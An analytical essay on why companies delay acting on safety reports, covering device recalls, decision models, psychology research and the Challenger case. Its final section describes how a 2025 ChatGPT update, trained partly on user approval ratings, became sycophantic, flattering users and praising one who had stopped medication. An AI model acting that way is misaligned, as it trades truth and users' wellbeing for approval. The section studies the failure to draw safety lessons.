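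### Late reports to the FDA

The FDA's 30-day deadline for reports from device makers, which Philips missed for years, lets researchers measure one kind of delay directly. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) compared the date the maker said it had learned of an event with the date the FDA received the report, for 4,432,548 reports from September 2019 to December 2022.

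Makers sent 71 percent of the adverse event reports on time. The journal's press release, BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, says more than 1.2 million missed the deadline, but that total includes 685,094 reports with a missing or invalid date. About 600,000 reports, or 16 percent of those with usable dates, were provably late. Two thirds of these late reports arrived more than six months after the maker learned of the event.

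Device makers were late with 7 percent of death reports, 13 percent of injury reports and 14 percent of malfunction reports. This suggests that they reported the worst cases more promptly, although MedTech Dive notes that many reports misclassify deaths as injuries or malfunctions. But a larger share of reports was late for the highest-risk devices than for the lowest-risk ones, at 22.4 percent against 6.9 percent of reports with usable dates.

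Three of 3,028 companies sent 54.8 percent of the late reports. Becton Dickinson (BD) alone sent 25.2 percent, ahead of Medtronic and Dentsply, according to *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data* (Schneider, 2025). BD told MedTech Dive that its reports came from a review of two million old service records after a March 2020 inspection, not from customer complaints it had held back. If so, BD had the field signals but had not recognized them as reportable, and a company that searches its old files thoroughly will look worse in these figures than one that never does.

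The late reports often came in large batches. The maker of one glucose monitor steadily sent reports on time, then sent all the late ones in the month of the recall. Perhaps the company searched its old records only when preparing the recall, or perhaps it had been withholding the reports. The researchers mention both deliberate withholding and the time needed to verify events as possible reasons for delay. Verification could explain a report that arrives in the sixth week better than one that arrives after six months. The study contains no evidence about motive, and it could not measure whether the delays harmed anyone.

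### When waiting pays

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company has found a defect. A recall now costs 100. If the company waits a year and nobody outside finds out, the cost is only 70, because customers will have thrown some units away, the engineers may have found a cheaper repair, and the product will have sold for another year without bad publicity. If someone does find out, the cost is 300, including the recall, a fine, damages and lost sales. At a 10 percent chance of exposure, the average cost of waiting is

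0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 300 = 93,

so the company saves 7 by waiting. If R is the cost of a recall now, H the cost of waiting unnoticed and E the cost of waiting and being found out, waiting pays as long as the chance of exposure is below

(R − H) / (E − H) = 30 / 230, or about 13 percent.

| Change to the example | R | H | E | Average cost of waiting at 10% | Waiting pays below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
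| None | 100 | 70 | 300 | 93 | 13% |
| Exposure brings a further fine of 100 | 100 | 70 | 400 | 103 | 9% |
| Injury claims of 20 arrive in either case | 100 | 90 | 320 | 113 | 4% |
| Investors punish the first recall by 10 | 110 | 70 | 300 | 93 | 17% |

The fine of 100 adds only 10 to the average cost of waiting, because the company pays it one time in ten. Injury claims of 20 add the full 20, because injured customers can sue even if nobody identifies the defect. Better outside detection works as well as a fine. If the chance of exposure rises to 20 percent and everything else stays the same, waiting costs 116.

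The company's calculation leaves out any harm it does not pay for. If a year's delay causes 80 in harm beyond what the company pays the people injured, waiting costs society 173, compared with 100 for a recall, but the company still saves 7 by waiting.

Doubt about whether the defect is real changes the result more than any of these. If the chance that it is real is one in two, and ignoring a harmless fault costs nothing, the expected cost of waiting falls from 93 to 46.5. A recall still costs 100 and may be unnecessary. Exposure would have to cost 1,370 instead of 300 before an immediate recall became cheaper. A regulator that relied on fines of that size would also push companies into recalling many harmless products.

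Investigating is the better response to doubt, but a company has a reason to investigate only if the answer could change its decision. With the original figures, it would wait even if it knew the defect was real, so an investigation is worth nothing to it. If exposure costs 700, waiting with a real defect costs 133, which is 33 more than a recall. A company unsure whether the defect is real would still rather wait than recall without investigating, but it would now pay up to 16.5 for an investigation that settled the question. A moderate penalty can therefore help by making it worthwhile to investigate.

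### The same choice with sales and a regulator

Mao, Dong and Lee (2022), in *Before It’s Too Late*, work out these choices for a product that sells over many years. Sales follow a Bass curve, which rises as buyers copy one another and falls as the market fills up. In simplified form, once the firm knows that a defect is serious, its profit is

profit = m × S − (c + r) × U − D,

where m is the margin on each unit, S the number of units it sells from the time it notices the defect until production ends, c the cost of recalling a unit, r the compensation per unit, U the number of units sold by the date of the recall, and D the penalty for delay. Waiting raises S, because the bad publicity comes later and the product stays on the market longer. It also raises U and D, since the firm must eventually repair everything it has sold in the meantime and answer for the delay.

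The firm considers waiting when it notices the defect early in the product's life, when publicity about a recall would hurt sales badly, and when the margin is large compared with the cost of the recall. A firm that would wait also investigates less, and it cuts its effort further when the defect is more likely to require a recall. If a recall is certain to be needed, the firm makes no effort to speed up the investigation, because finding out sooner would bring it no profit and would start the period for which the regulator can penalize it.

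A steeper penalty for delay makes a firm recall sooner, but if the regulator counts the delay from the end of the investigation, the firm can reduce the penalty by pretending that the investigation took longer. The 13-day average that GM gave NHTSA, which counted only from the formal stage of its recall process, shows how much the starting point matters. The three economists propose also penalizing the length of a sham investigation, or imposing a large fixed fine on firms caught hiding evidence.

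They also tested the model's implications on car industry data and found supporting evidence. But some of the same patterns could arise without any calculation. Early in a car model's life, few cars are on the road and few complaints come in, so honest engineers would also take longer to deal with a defect they noticed early.

The chance that a hidden defect is exposed depends partly on the regulator. *Cover-Up of Vehicle Defects* (Cho, DeMiguel and Hwang, 2020) models the regulator's choices as well as the carmaker's. In the model, a carmaker receives a private and imperfect sign of a defect and decides whether to report it. The regulator then decides whether to investigate, and may still learn of a hidden defect later from consumers' complaints. The American regulator announces ongoing investigations and the British one does not. Under both policies, the carmaker gains from a cover-up when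 the defect probably exists but would do only moderate harm. Under the American policy alone, it also gains from hiding a possible defect that could do serious harm, when the chance that the defect exists is moderate, because announcing the investigation would frighten buyers away even if the car turned out to be safe.

The announcement policy also makes the American regulator more reluctant to investigate. In the model, the policy is better for society only when the harm and the recall cost are both very high and the defect is likely to exist. The researchers suggest keeping investigations of the most harmful suspected defects confidential, or announcing only those that pass a first stage. Their model includes the sales lost when a suspected car proves safe, but a confidential investigation also leaves drivers of a dangerous car without the kind of interim advice that Toyota and GM owners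 needed.

Outside detection failed in GM's case. NHTSA considered opening a formal investigation of the ignition switch in 2007 and again in 2010, and decided both times that there was no clear trend. Regulators also rarely order recalls. *FDA Fails to Protect Americans From Medical Device Industry*, from the American think tank CEPR, cites a December 2025 report by Congress's auditors which found that the FDA had ordered only four device recalls since 1990. Companies began the rest themselves, including 3,934 from 2020 to 2024, though the possibility of an FDA order may have persuaded some of them to act.

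### Greed or confusion

These models assume that the company understands what it is choosing. Cho and colleagues present GM as a firm that knew of its defect as early as 2004 and deliberately hid it. That description fits GM after the spring of 2012. Before that, according to GM's own inquiry, the engineers did not know that a stall disabled the airbags. They considered stalling an annoyance, and cost is a legitimate basis for deciding whether to fix an annoyance.

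The example shows why the two explanations are hard to separate. Engineers who believe that nobody can be hurt will expect exposure to cost less, say 75 instead of 300, because it would do little more than irritate some customers. They then calculate that waiting costs 70.5, and they wait in good faith. Larger fines for hiding safety defects would not change their minds, because they would not think the fines applied to them until they found out that the airbags fail.

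Much of the statistical evidence fits both explanations, that companies misunderstand complaints and that they have incentives to delay. Jia's finding that clear complaints speed up recalls suggests that companies are often slow because they don't understand the complaints, but a clear complaint is also easier for a regulator or a lawyer to use. In a study of 528 toy recalls by 216 American firms between 1993 and 2008, described in strategy+business, the type of defect affected the time to recall. Cho and colleagues report in their review of earlier research that design flaws took longer than manufacturing faults. A design flaw is expensive to admit because it is in every unit, and it is also harder to recognize because every unit matches its drawings. The effect of a chief executive's tenure is better evidence of incentives, because a change of chief executive doesn't in itself make complaints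 clearer, although a review by the new one may.

Incentives can also produce ignorance, because a company that would gain by waiting has little reason to pay for the test that would show whether its product is dangerous. Its staff may honestly not know for years. An inquiry that finds nobody understood the danger still has to ask why the company didn't pay for the test.

### Defects that nobody recalled

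Recall statistics leave out both the defects that companies successfully hide and the false alarms they investigate and rightly dismiss. Damavandi and Astvansh (2024) point out that earlier research on regulators' investigations looked almost exclusively at those that ended in a recall. Studies limited to recalls cannot estimate how often waiting was the right decision.

A simple count of recalls is ambiguous for the same reason. In a third study, Jia examined 19 carmakers between 1994 and 2019 and found fewer recalls where one person was both chief executive and chair of the board. Such companies may build better cars, or their boards may be worse at getting bad news disclosed. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations because it covers so few firms and does not measure the defects they did not recall.

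The start of a delay is just as uncertain. The toy study counted from the day the product first went on sale, so a flaw that took three years to appear would count as three years of delay. Mills reports that FDA-regulated companies take about 90 days on average to start a recall after becoming aware of a defect, but the companies supply the awareness date themselves. GM could have argued that its delay began in 2001, 2004, 2012 or 2013. Carmakers send NHTSA written chronologies of their decisions, and Astvansh (2022), in *The Recall Decision Exposed*, extracted the dates for 2,120 recalls by 27 manufacturers between 2009 and 2018. A senior NHTSA official told Astvansh that the agency did not have this information in a form it could analyze.

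Comparing countries can reveal some of the missing defects. Geng collected recalls by multinational carmakers in China and the United States from 2004 to 2020. If a carmaker recalls a design in one country but not the other, the second country's records omit a defect that the carmaker knows about. Different parts, roads or climates may justify some of these gaps. Ford's fuel pumps, for example, failed more often in hot weather. The comparison also cannot reveal a defect that the carmaker has not recalled anywhere.

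## Why bad news loses force: experiments, surveys and theory

A defect report passes between several people before the company makes a decision, and any of them can drop it, soften it or explain it away without meaning harm. Recall statistics leave this out because they record only one date on which the company learned of the defect. Psychologists have mostly used laboratory experiments to study how people pass on bad news, so their results need checking against what happened at the carmakers and device makers.

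### Keeping quiet

In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser coined the term "MUM effect" for people's tendency to keep "mum" about undesirable messages. Each of their volunteers learned, apparently by chance, that another participant who had not yet arrived should phone home about good or bad news. When that person arrived, volunteers were more likely to say what kind of news it was if it was good. According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, Rosen and Tesser wanted to rule out other motives, such as an existing relationship or fear of punishment. The volunteers had not caused the news and had nothing to lose by delivering it.

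The effect has held up well. *Breaking Good and Bad News* (2010), which reports a similar experiment, describes it as robust. In *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, an experiment with 309 people, messengers were more reluctant to give bad news than good news, whether the recipient contacted them in person, by text or by email. A private fear of distressing the recipient seemed to explain their reluctance better than a wish to look good. In *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown*, researchers left apparently lost postcards on public transport in five European cities. Finders sent on more cards with good news than with bad, but only when the message was important, and not in Madrid.

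Nobody has measured the MUM effect on reports of dangerous products, but even a small effect could matter in a company because it applies at every handover. Suppose, with invented figures, that each person passes on good news 95 percent of the time and bad news 80 percent of the time. After five handovers, 77 percent of the good news gets through (0.95^5) but only 33 percent of the bad (0.8^5). With a second, independent route of the same length, 55 percent of the bad news would get through by at least one route.

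Employees also stay silent because they fear for their jobs, a motive that Rosen and Tesser deliberately removed from their experiments. The GM quality manager held back on safety because the company had driven out his predecessor, not because he worried about upsetting anyone. Staff often stay silent without being threatened. *Managing Insidious Barriers to Upward Communication in Organizations* (Starbuck, 2016) draws on research by James Detert and Amy Edmondson, who found that employees follow unspoken rules of self-censorship, such as raising a problem only with solid data or a solution in hand. This seemingly polite rule would have silenced anyone at GM who knew in 2012 that the switch was deadly but had no repair to offer.

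A company cannot tell how much its employees are withholding by counting their suggestions. UNC Executive Development's *Employees Have a Voice* explains that speaking up and staying silent are separate behaviors, so the same employee may offer plenty of ideas and still withhold a worry. Heavy use of a reporting program such as GM's "Speak Up for Safety" is therefore only weak evidence that staff are reporting the hazards that matter.

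Reluctance to pass on bad news does not explain every case. Gioia was free to recommend a Pinto recall and says he didn't see the reports as bad news, since they matched neither of the two cues he used. In Tyler, the hospital's physicist told AECL about the burned patient and asked about other accidents, so the failure lay with the people who answered him.

### The person who hears it

Managers can discourage reports before anyone makes them. Nathanael Fast, Ethan Burris and Caroline Bartel suspected that managers who doubt their own competence find suggestions threatening. They surveyed 41 managers and 148 of their staff at a multinational oil company (described in Fradera, 2014, *What I don't hear can't hurt me*). Staff whose managers had less confidence in their own ability tended to speak up less and to say that their manager did not encourage it.

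A survey like this can't show whether insecurity silences staff or silent staff make a manager insecure, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They asked 131 employed people to imagine managing an airline whose customers were complaining more and more. Some learned that they were performing impressively, and others that people were questioning their competence. In the story, the participant was announcing a solution at a meeting when a maintenance chief proposed a different one. Participants whose competence was in question thought less of his expertise and were less willing to adopt his plan or ask for his help in future. The difference disappeared when participants first wrote briefly about their own good qualities, which suggests that they were protecting their self-esteem.

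The maintenance chief, however, contradicted his manager in front of others and had his own plan, unlike a service adviser who passes on a complaint about a stall. The explanation also fits some of the case histories badly. AECL and Toyota seem to have dismissed reports because AECL was too confident in its machine and Toyota in its process.

*Why Managers Do Not Seek Voice from Employees* offers a rival explanation, that managers ask for concerns when they believe they have the power to act on them. A manager with no budget for repairs gains little by hearing about another defect. This explanation better fits the middle ranks of GM, where engineers in 2005 could propose fixes but had to justify each one to a committee. The two explanations call for different remedies, because reassuring a manager does not give them a budget.

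Researchers at the London School of Economics have begun to study how people respond to safety concerns in real emergencies. Tom Reader and Alex Gillespie had earlier reviewed research on "safety voice", meaning speaking up to prevent harm. According to Psych Safety's *Speaking Up to Prevent Harm*, the review covered 48 articles and listed 256 factors that affect whether people speak up. Much less was known about how listeners respond, which Reader and Gillespie call "safety listening", and most studies of it relied on questionnaires. In *Safety listening in high-risk situations*, Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie analyzed 45 transcripts of what flight crews said before crashes and near misses. Their 2025 paper, *The Ecological Assessment of Responses to Speaking-up tool*, turned this approach into a method for consistently coding responses in recorded conversations.

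*Safety listening* (Pandolfo, 2025) applied the method to 412 incidents. When crews had lost track of their situation, listening to a concern helped them understand it again, and the incidents were then less severe. This is better evidence than a role-play because the danger was real and the incidents varied in severity. However, the concerns that are easiest to understand may also be about the problems that are easiest to fix, which would produce some of the same pattern. The findings may also not carry over to a carmaker, because in a cockpit the person who speaks up sits beside the person who can act and both will suffer if they are wrong, whereas the people at GM who heard about the stalls were not in the cars.

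### When complaints become a threat

A customer's complaint may also have to get past the department responsible for it. Christian Homburg and Andreas Fürst, two marketing researchers, argue that employees see complaints as a threat to their reputation, resources or job security, and protect themselves in seven ways:

- making it hard to complain
- treating complainants with hostility
- failing to pass complaints to the people who manage them
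- failing to pass them to senior managers
- handling them badly
- not analyzing their causes
- ignoring them in decisions

The first two damage intake, the next two escalation, and analysis is part of triage.

Researchers approached the managers responsible for complaints at 1,707 companies and received 379 usable replies. Of these managers, 110 supplied lists of customers who had recently complained, and the researchers interviewed five customers of each company. The more defensively a company behaved, according to its manager, the less satisfied its customers were with how it had handled their complaints, and the less they believed it was trying to keep the problems from recurring. Since managers rated the behavior and customers rated the result, this link is more convincing than one drawn from a single questionnaire.

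Companies behaved less defensively where leaders and training supported complaint handling and where the culture put customers first. These two factors explained 68 percent of the differences in defensiveness, but the same manager rated both factors and the defensiveness, which probably inflates the figure. Only 6 percent of the companies first identified took part in the whole study, and their managers chose which customers to list. Most of the complaints presumably had nothing to do with safety. The results show that defensiveness can be measured and that customers notice it, but not how often it hides a hazard.

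Claes Fornell and Robert Westbrook surveyed companies for a 1984 article on the "vicious circle" of consumer complaints. They found that when complaints made up a larger share of what a consumer affairs department heard from customers, the department was more isolated from management decisions and its staff were more reluctant to pass the complaints on. They attributed this partly to the low standing of people who always bring bad news. The circle continues because an isolated department cannot get the causes fixed, so more complaints arrive.

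If they are right, warnings lose influence just as they become more numerous. But a survey taken at one time cannot show that there is a vicious circle, because badly run companies might both neglect their complaints departments and sell worse products, with neither causing the other. The histories of GM and Philips also contain too little about the standing of the people who received complaints to settle the question. The Toyota panel's proposal for a complaints team that reported to the president would help under either explanation.

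Executives who hear few complaints can end up with too favorable a picture. Tomas Hult, Forrest Morgeson and colleagues compared about 70,000 American customer surveys with 1,068 responses from the companies' managers, and found that managers overestimated how satisfied and loyal their customers were. The study did not cover hazards, but GM made a similar mistake about one when its engineers treated stalling as an annoyance, though owners of another GM model had told NHTSA that it was dangerous. GM could have checked this cheaply with a telephone survey of Cobalt owners.

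### Near misses and lucky outcomes

A report is especially easy to dismiss when nobody got hurt. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked a group of students and a group of NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions ended in a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Both groups rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the successful one. They rated the manager whose mission failed differently. In further experiments, people who knew of earlier near misses chose a riskier option than people who did not. They felt safer, although they did not necessarily think failure was less likely.

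One could defend them, since every escape is some evidence that the danger is smaller than feared. An invented example shows when this defense fails. Engineers think there is a 10 percent chance that a spacecraft's seal is fragile. A sound seal is damaged on 2 percent of flights and never fails. A fragile one is damaged on 20 percent of flights, and one time in ten the damage destroys the craft. A craft then returns safely with a damaged seal. A sound design would produce this result on 2 percent of flights and a fragile one on 18 percent, so

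chance that the seal is fragile = (0.1 × 0.18) / (0.1 × 0.18 + 0.9 × 0.02) = 50 percent.

An engineer who records only that the craft came home gets

(0.1 × 0.98) / (0.1 × 0.98 + 0.9 × 1) = 9.8 percent.

The safe return is slightly reassuring, but the damage is far more alarming, so recording the flight as a success leaves out the more important evidence.

People's response to a near miss depends on how they interpret it. Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, reprints a summary of later experiments by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin. In those experiments, people underestimated the danger and took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. Seeing the same event as a disaster that almost happened makes people more careful. The reassuring view seems to be the usual one. According to AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, an article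 for workplace safety professionals, most people see a near miss as a false alarm until something bad happens.

Airline records show the same weakness outside the laboratory. In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses*, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) analyzed American carriers from 1990 to 2007. Airlines improved after accidents, whether their own or a competitor's, and after near misses with obvious danger, but not after near misses that gave no clear warning of significant danger. Airlines have unusually strong reasons to learn from such events, so a company selling breathing machines would probably do no better.

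Leaders may be able to change this. Design World, an engineering magazine, reports on a study of problems during NASA's unmanned missions between 1989 and 2010. Staff recognized more near misses when leaders stressed safety over goals like efficiency, and when they emphasized a project's significance. The study was observational, and projects that leaders call significant may also get more scrutiny.

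Near misses explain much of the GM and Therac cases. Each driver who coasted to the roadside and restarted the engine seemed to confirm that a stall was harmless, and staff in Chicago treated the Therac-20's blown fuses as a maintenance problem. Near misses don't explain the Guidant case, where engineers were counting actual failures, or the Philips case, where any harm from the foam would have been slow and hard to see.

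The same habit affects how companies judge the people who make safety decisions. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students 15 medical cases and asked them to rate the thinking behind each decision from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but killed 8 percent of patients. Students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. They were given the same odds each time, so the difference came from luck. Across all the matched pairs of cases, they rated the decision higher after a success 44 percent of the time and higher after a failure 9 percent of the time.

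The result came from only twenty students, but it held up in a much larger test. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom read only one version. The gap in ratings between success and failure was 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, larger than in the original. At 0.77, the average person who read about a success rated the decision higher than about 78 percent of those who read about a failure. Even people who said that outcomes should not count showed the bias.

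Professionals show this bias too. *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* (Lefgren, Platt and Price, 2015) found that professional basketball coaches were more likely to change strategy after a loss than after a win, even when the loss was so narrow that it revealed nothing about the team. Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game* reports a 17 percent increase in lineup changes, based on more than 20,000 games. *Replication* (2023) repeated the analysis and found the same pattern in women's and college basketball and in American football, though it had weakened over time in some cases. Coaches get quick feedback and can lose their jobs, so experience and high stakes evidently don't remove the bias.

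Judging a safety department's decisions by their outcomes favors waiting. If a reviewer closes a case on a real but rare hazard, usually nothing happens for a long time, and the decision looks sound. A manager who recalls the product prevents the accidents, so nothing happens then either, but the company has a large bill. Bonuses based only on results would reward the reviewer and penalize the manager.

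Baron and Hershey allow judging by outcomes when the evaluator can't find out what the decision-maker knew, especially if the decision-maker has reason to mislead. Regulators and juries are often in that position. The GM employees who took no notes at safety meetings made it harder for anyone to defend a reasonable decision that had turned out badly, because they left little evidence besides the deaths to judge it by.

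### How a warning becomes normal

The delays at GM and Philips lasted a decade, far longer than the hour an experiment takes. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in January 1986, killing seven people. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) explains how a group can come to accept a danger over years. She called this process normalization of deviance, in which people come to treat as normal something they once considered a warning by their own standards.

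The shuttle's booster rockets had joints sealed with rubber O-rings, and the design assumed that hot gas would never damage them. After the second flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one. They investigated, decided that a ring could lose more material than that and still seal, and classified the risk as acceptable. The next damage fell within what they expected. Each time worse damage appeared, they extended the limit, with tests, calculations and a formal review. Vaughan concluded that managers had mostly followed the rules, though she had expected to find them knowingly breaking rules to keep to the schedule.

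The engineers argued that a ring eroded to a third of the depth at which it would fail had a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission into the accident, objected that the rings were not supposed to erode at all, so erosion was a sign that nobody understood the joint. His objection gives a practical test. Accepting a deviation is legitimate learning if engineers can explain why it happens and predict how far it will go, and it is normalization if they have only seen it happen without disaster.

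Vaughan's account does not cover everyone at the time, because some engineers had not come to see the damage as normal. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the boosters, warned in a 1985 memo that a failed joint could cost lives. On the night before the accident, he and his colleagues argued against launching, but their managers overruled them. NASA later repeated the pattern with insulating foam, which had struck shuttles on many flights before a strike fatally damaged *Columbia* in 2003.

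Among the product cases, the theory best fits the Therac-25 operators, for whom malfunction messages had become routine. It also fits Guidant, where each new short circuit fell within the expected failure rate. It only partly fits GM, whose engineers classified the stall as harmless almost at once rather than gradually relaxing a standard. It doesn't fit GM's conduct after the spring of 2012 at all, because the people handling the case knew by then that the switch was deadly.

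Vaughan's second idea, structural secrecy, is that the way an organization divides its work and summarizes its information can keep people ignorant even if nobody hides anything. Before each shuttle launch, engineers reported to a series of reviews, and each level received a shorter summary than the one below. The senior officials who approved the *Challenger* launch never heard that engineers had opposed it the night before. GM's separate records of stalls and airbag failures are another clear example. But circulating documents better would not have fixed the "GM nod".

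In the 1970s, the British sociologist Barry Turner had noticed that the missing information was often available outside the organization. He studied official inquiries into disasters and found that most of the disasters had what he called an incubation period, during which events that contradict accepted beliefs about hazards accumulate unnoticed. One of his cases was Aberfan, the Welsh village where a heap of coal waste slid onto a school in October 1966 and killed 144 people, 116 of them children. Three years earlier, a local council engineer had written to the National Coal Board about the danger to the school. In several of the disasters Turner examined, organizations dismissed such complaints because they assumed they understood the hazard better than outsiders did.

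Outsiders also spotted the problem at GM, where a police officer and university researchers were the first to connect the switch to the airbags. Outsiders are sometimes wrong, as most Audi drivers were about their brakes, and the inquiries Turner studied leave out complaints that came to nothing. But the Coal Board could have surveyed the heap without believing the council's engineer, and GM could have used a Cobalt to test the police officer's theory in an afternoon.

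## AI companies: reports about how a model behaves

A company that runs a chatbot can check a user's report even more easily than GM could have checked the police officer's. The conversation in which something went wrong is usually on the company's own servers, although privacy rules may limit who can read it. The company can also repair the product without asking anyone to visit a dealer. In April 2025, OpenAI took about a day to roll ChatGPT back to an earlier version of its model. AI companies therefore have less excuse than Ford or GM had to delay because evidence is missing or repairs are costly.

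Much of what outsiders know comes from the companies' own postmortems, which are written after an incident to explain what happened, why, and what will change. Each company chooses which incidents to write up and what to include. Journalists and former employees supply some of the rest.

### Thumbs up

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered or agreed with users at the expense of truth or their interests. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Other replies were dangerous. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former technology officials at US regulators, describes a user who said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied, "I'm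 proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a postmortem published a week after the release, tentatively traces the problem to training. OpenAI has a model answer prompts, scores the answers with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was reasonable because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

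An invented example shows how this can happen without anyone choosing to reward flattery. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If w is the weight on the main signal, then

reward = w × main signal + (1 − w) × user approval.

When w is 0.9, the candid answer scores 0.77 and the flattering answer scores 0.63. When w is 0.5, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.75 to 0.65. The ranking flips when w falls below two thirds, even though the answers stay the same.

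OpenAI checked the update in several ways before releasing it.

| Check | Result | Why it did not stop the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sets of test questions | Generally good | None tracked sycophancy |
| Safety tests | The finalists had scored among the highest | They mostly covered harm by malicious users |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users liked it | It measured approval and use |
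| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said it "felt" slightly off | OpenAI gave the trial more weight |

User approval is also a signal from the field, and here it was misleading. In the earlier cases the person at risk was unhappy with the product, as drivers are when their engine dies. But someone whose delusion a chatbot confirms may be delighted. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100,000 people try an update and it feeds the delusions of 50 of them. Those 50 probably rate it highly and come back every day, so they appear in the results among the most satisfied users. A larger trial would not help, because it would only add more such people who appear satisfied. OpenAI had also used approval to train the model, so a trial that measured approval could not provide an independent check.

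*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is the best inside account, based on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI wrote in its postmortem that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy before the launch. If they are right, OpenAI overruled a warning about a specific defect that its own published rules for its models prohibit, not just a vague unease. Some of the interviewees were anonymous and may have wanted credit for foresight, and the newspaper had sued OpenAI over copyright in 2023, but OpenAI also had reasons to prefer the milder version.

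OpenAI described its choice as whether to withhold an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update and later called that the wrong decision. OpenAI would have lost little by waiting a few weeks except the expected gain in use, though a company that blocked every update on a tester's hunch would release very few. The gain mattered because how often users returned was by then an important measure of success, and four employees said that trial users of the new version, known internally as HH, were more likely to come back daily. The evidence that users liked the product was therefore also evidence that the business would grow, which made it harder to doubt.

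OpenAI corrected the model quickly. Users who disliked its flattery began complaining at once, and by Sunday, two days after the release, OpenAI judged that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night and began the rollback on Monday. Users who liked the flattery had no reason to report it.

But OpenAI went back only one step, to a March version called GG. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to lose GG's gains in math, science and coding. A rollback takes little labor but can make a model less capable, and OpenAI accepted a milder form of the same defect to avoid that loss.

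OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to block launches over behavior problems even when trial results look good. Anthropic had already developed a sycophancy test in 2022. The programmer Willison (2025), who had called OpenAI's first explanation "relatively thin", compared the longer one to a good postmortem of a service outage. Three months after the rollback, Georgetown Law found that OpenAI had not arranged for anyone independent to verify the fixes. It also asked who had authorized the release and how OpenAI had notified users who received replies that raised safety concerns.

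### Emails to the chief executive

In March 2025, before the April update, Altman and other OpenAI executives got an influx of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman forwarded the emails to a few lieutenants and asked them to look into it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said this put the new behavior "on our radar".

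At GM, reports of stalls never reached senior leaders. At OpenAI, senior leaders received the reports first, but their staff weren't equipped to look for the problem. Investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of psychological distress. NHTSA's reporting system had a similar gap, with no code for ignition switches. The emails were also hard to recognize as complaints because the people who wrote them were thrilled.

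In the same month, OpenAI published research that its safety staff had done with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. They had expected the new humanlike voice to affect the results, but it made no difference. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes.

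The safety researchers suggested nudging people in very long sessions to take a break. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the researchers weren't sure how hard to push the product team for it, and that some colleagues thought the study too small and not rigorous enough. The idea lapsed until months later, after reports of severe harm to some users. The colleagues had a point. Lonely or unwell people may use a chatbot more, so the finding about heavy use does not show which came first. But a break reminder, like Toyota's advice to remove the floor mat, takes little effort, is easy to withdraw and makes sense under either explanation. The objection was a reason to do more research, yet OpenAI also let it delay the reminder.

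The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to the hospital and three died. These cases came from people who contacted a newspaper, or whose families did, so they can't be used to estimate how common such crises are. After releasing GPT-5, a less flattering model, in August, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07 percent of its weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The figure doesn't show whether ChatGPT caused the symptoms, because people who are already ill also use chatbots. Santa Clara University's *About chatbot psychosis* quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who warns that companies are more inclined to publish analyses that reflect well on them.

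Some users also disliked the correction, finding GPT-5 cold and feeling that they had lost a friend. In October, the head of ChatGPT announced a "Code Orange" over competition and told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. Staff who wanted a less agreeable model therefore had to argue against a company-wide target, though the memo does not show that anyone accepted more risk to reach it.

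### A report that nobody received

Allan Brooks, a Toronto recruiter with no history of mental illness, had asked ChatGPT about his dog and his weight. Michigan Public (2026) describes how in May 2025, after the rollback to GG, a question about pi led to a discussion of the nature of reality. Over about three weeks, 300 hours and more than a million words, ChatGPT's replies convinced him that he had made a mathematical discovery on which the fate of the world depended. Another chatbot, Google's Gemini, helped him stop believing this.

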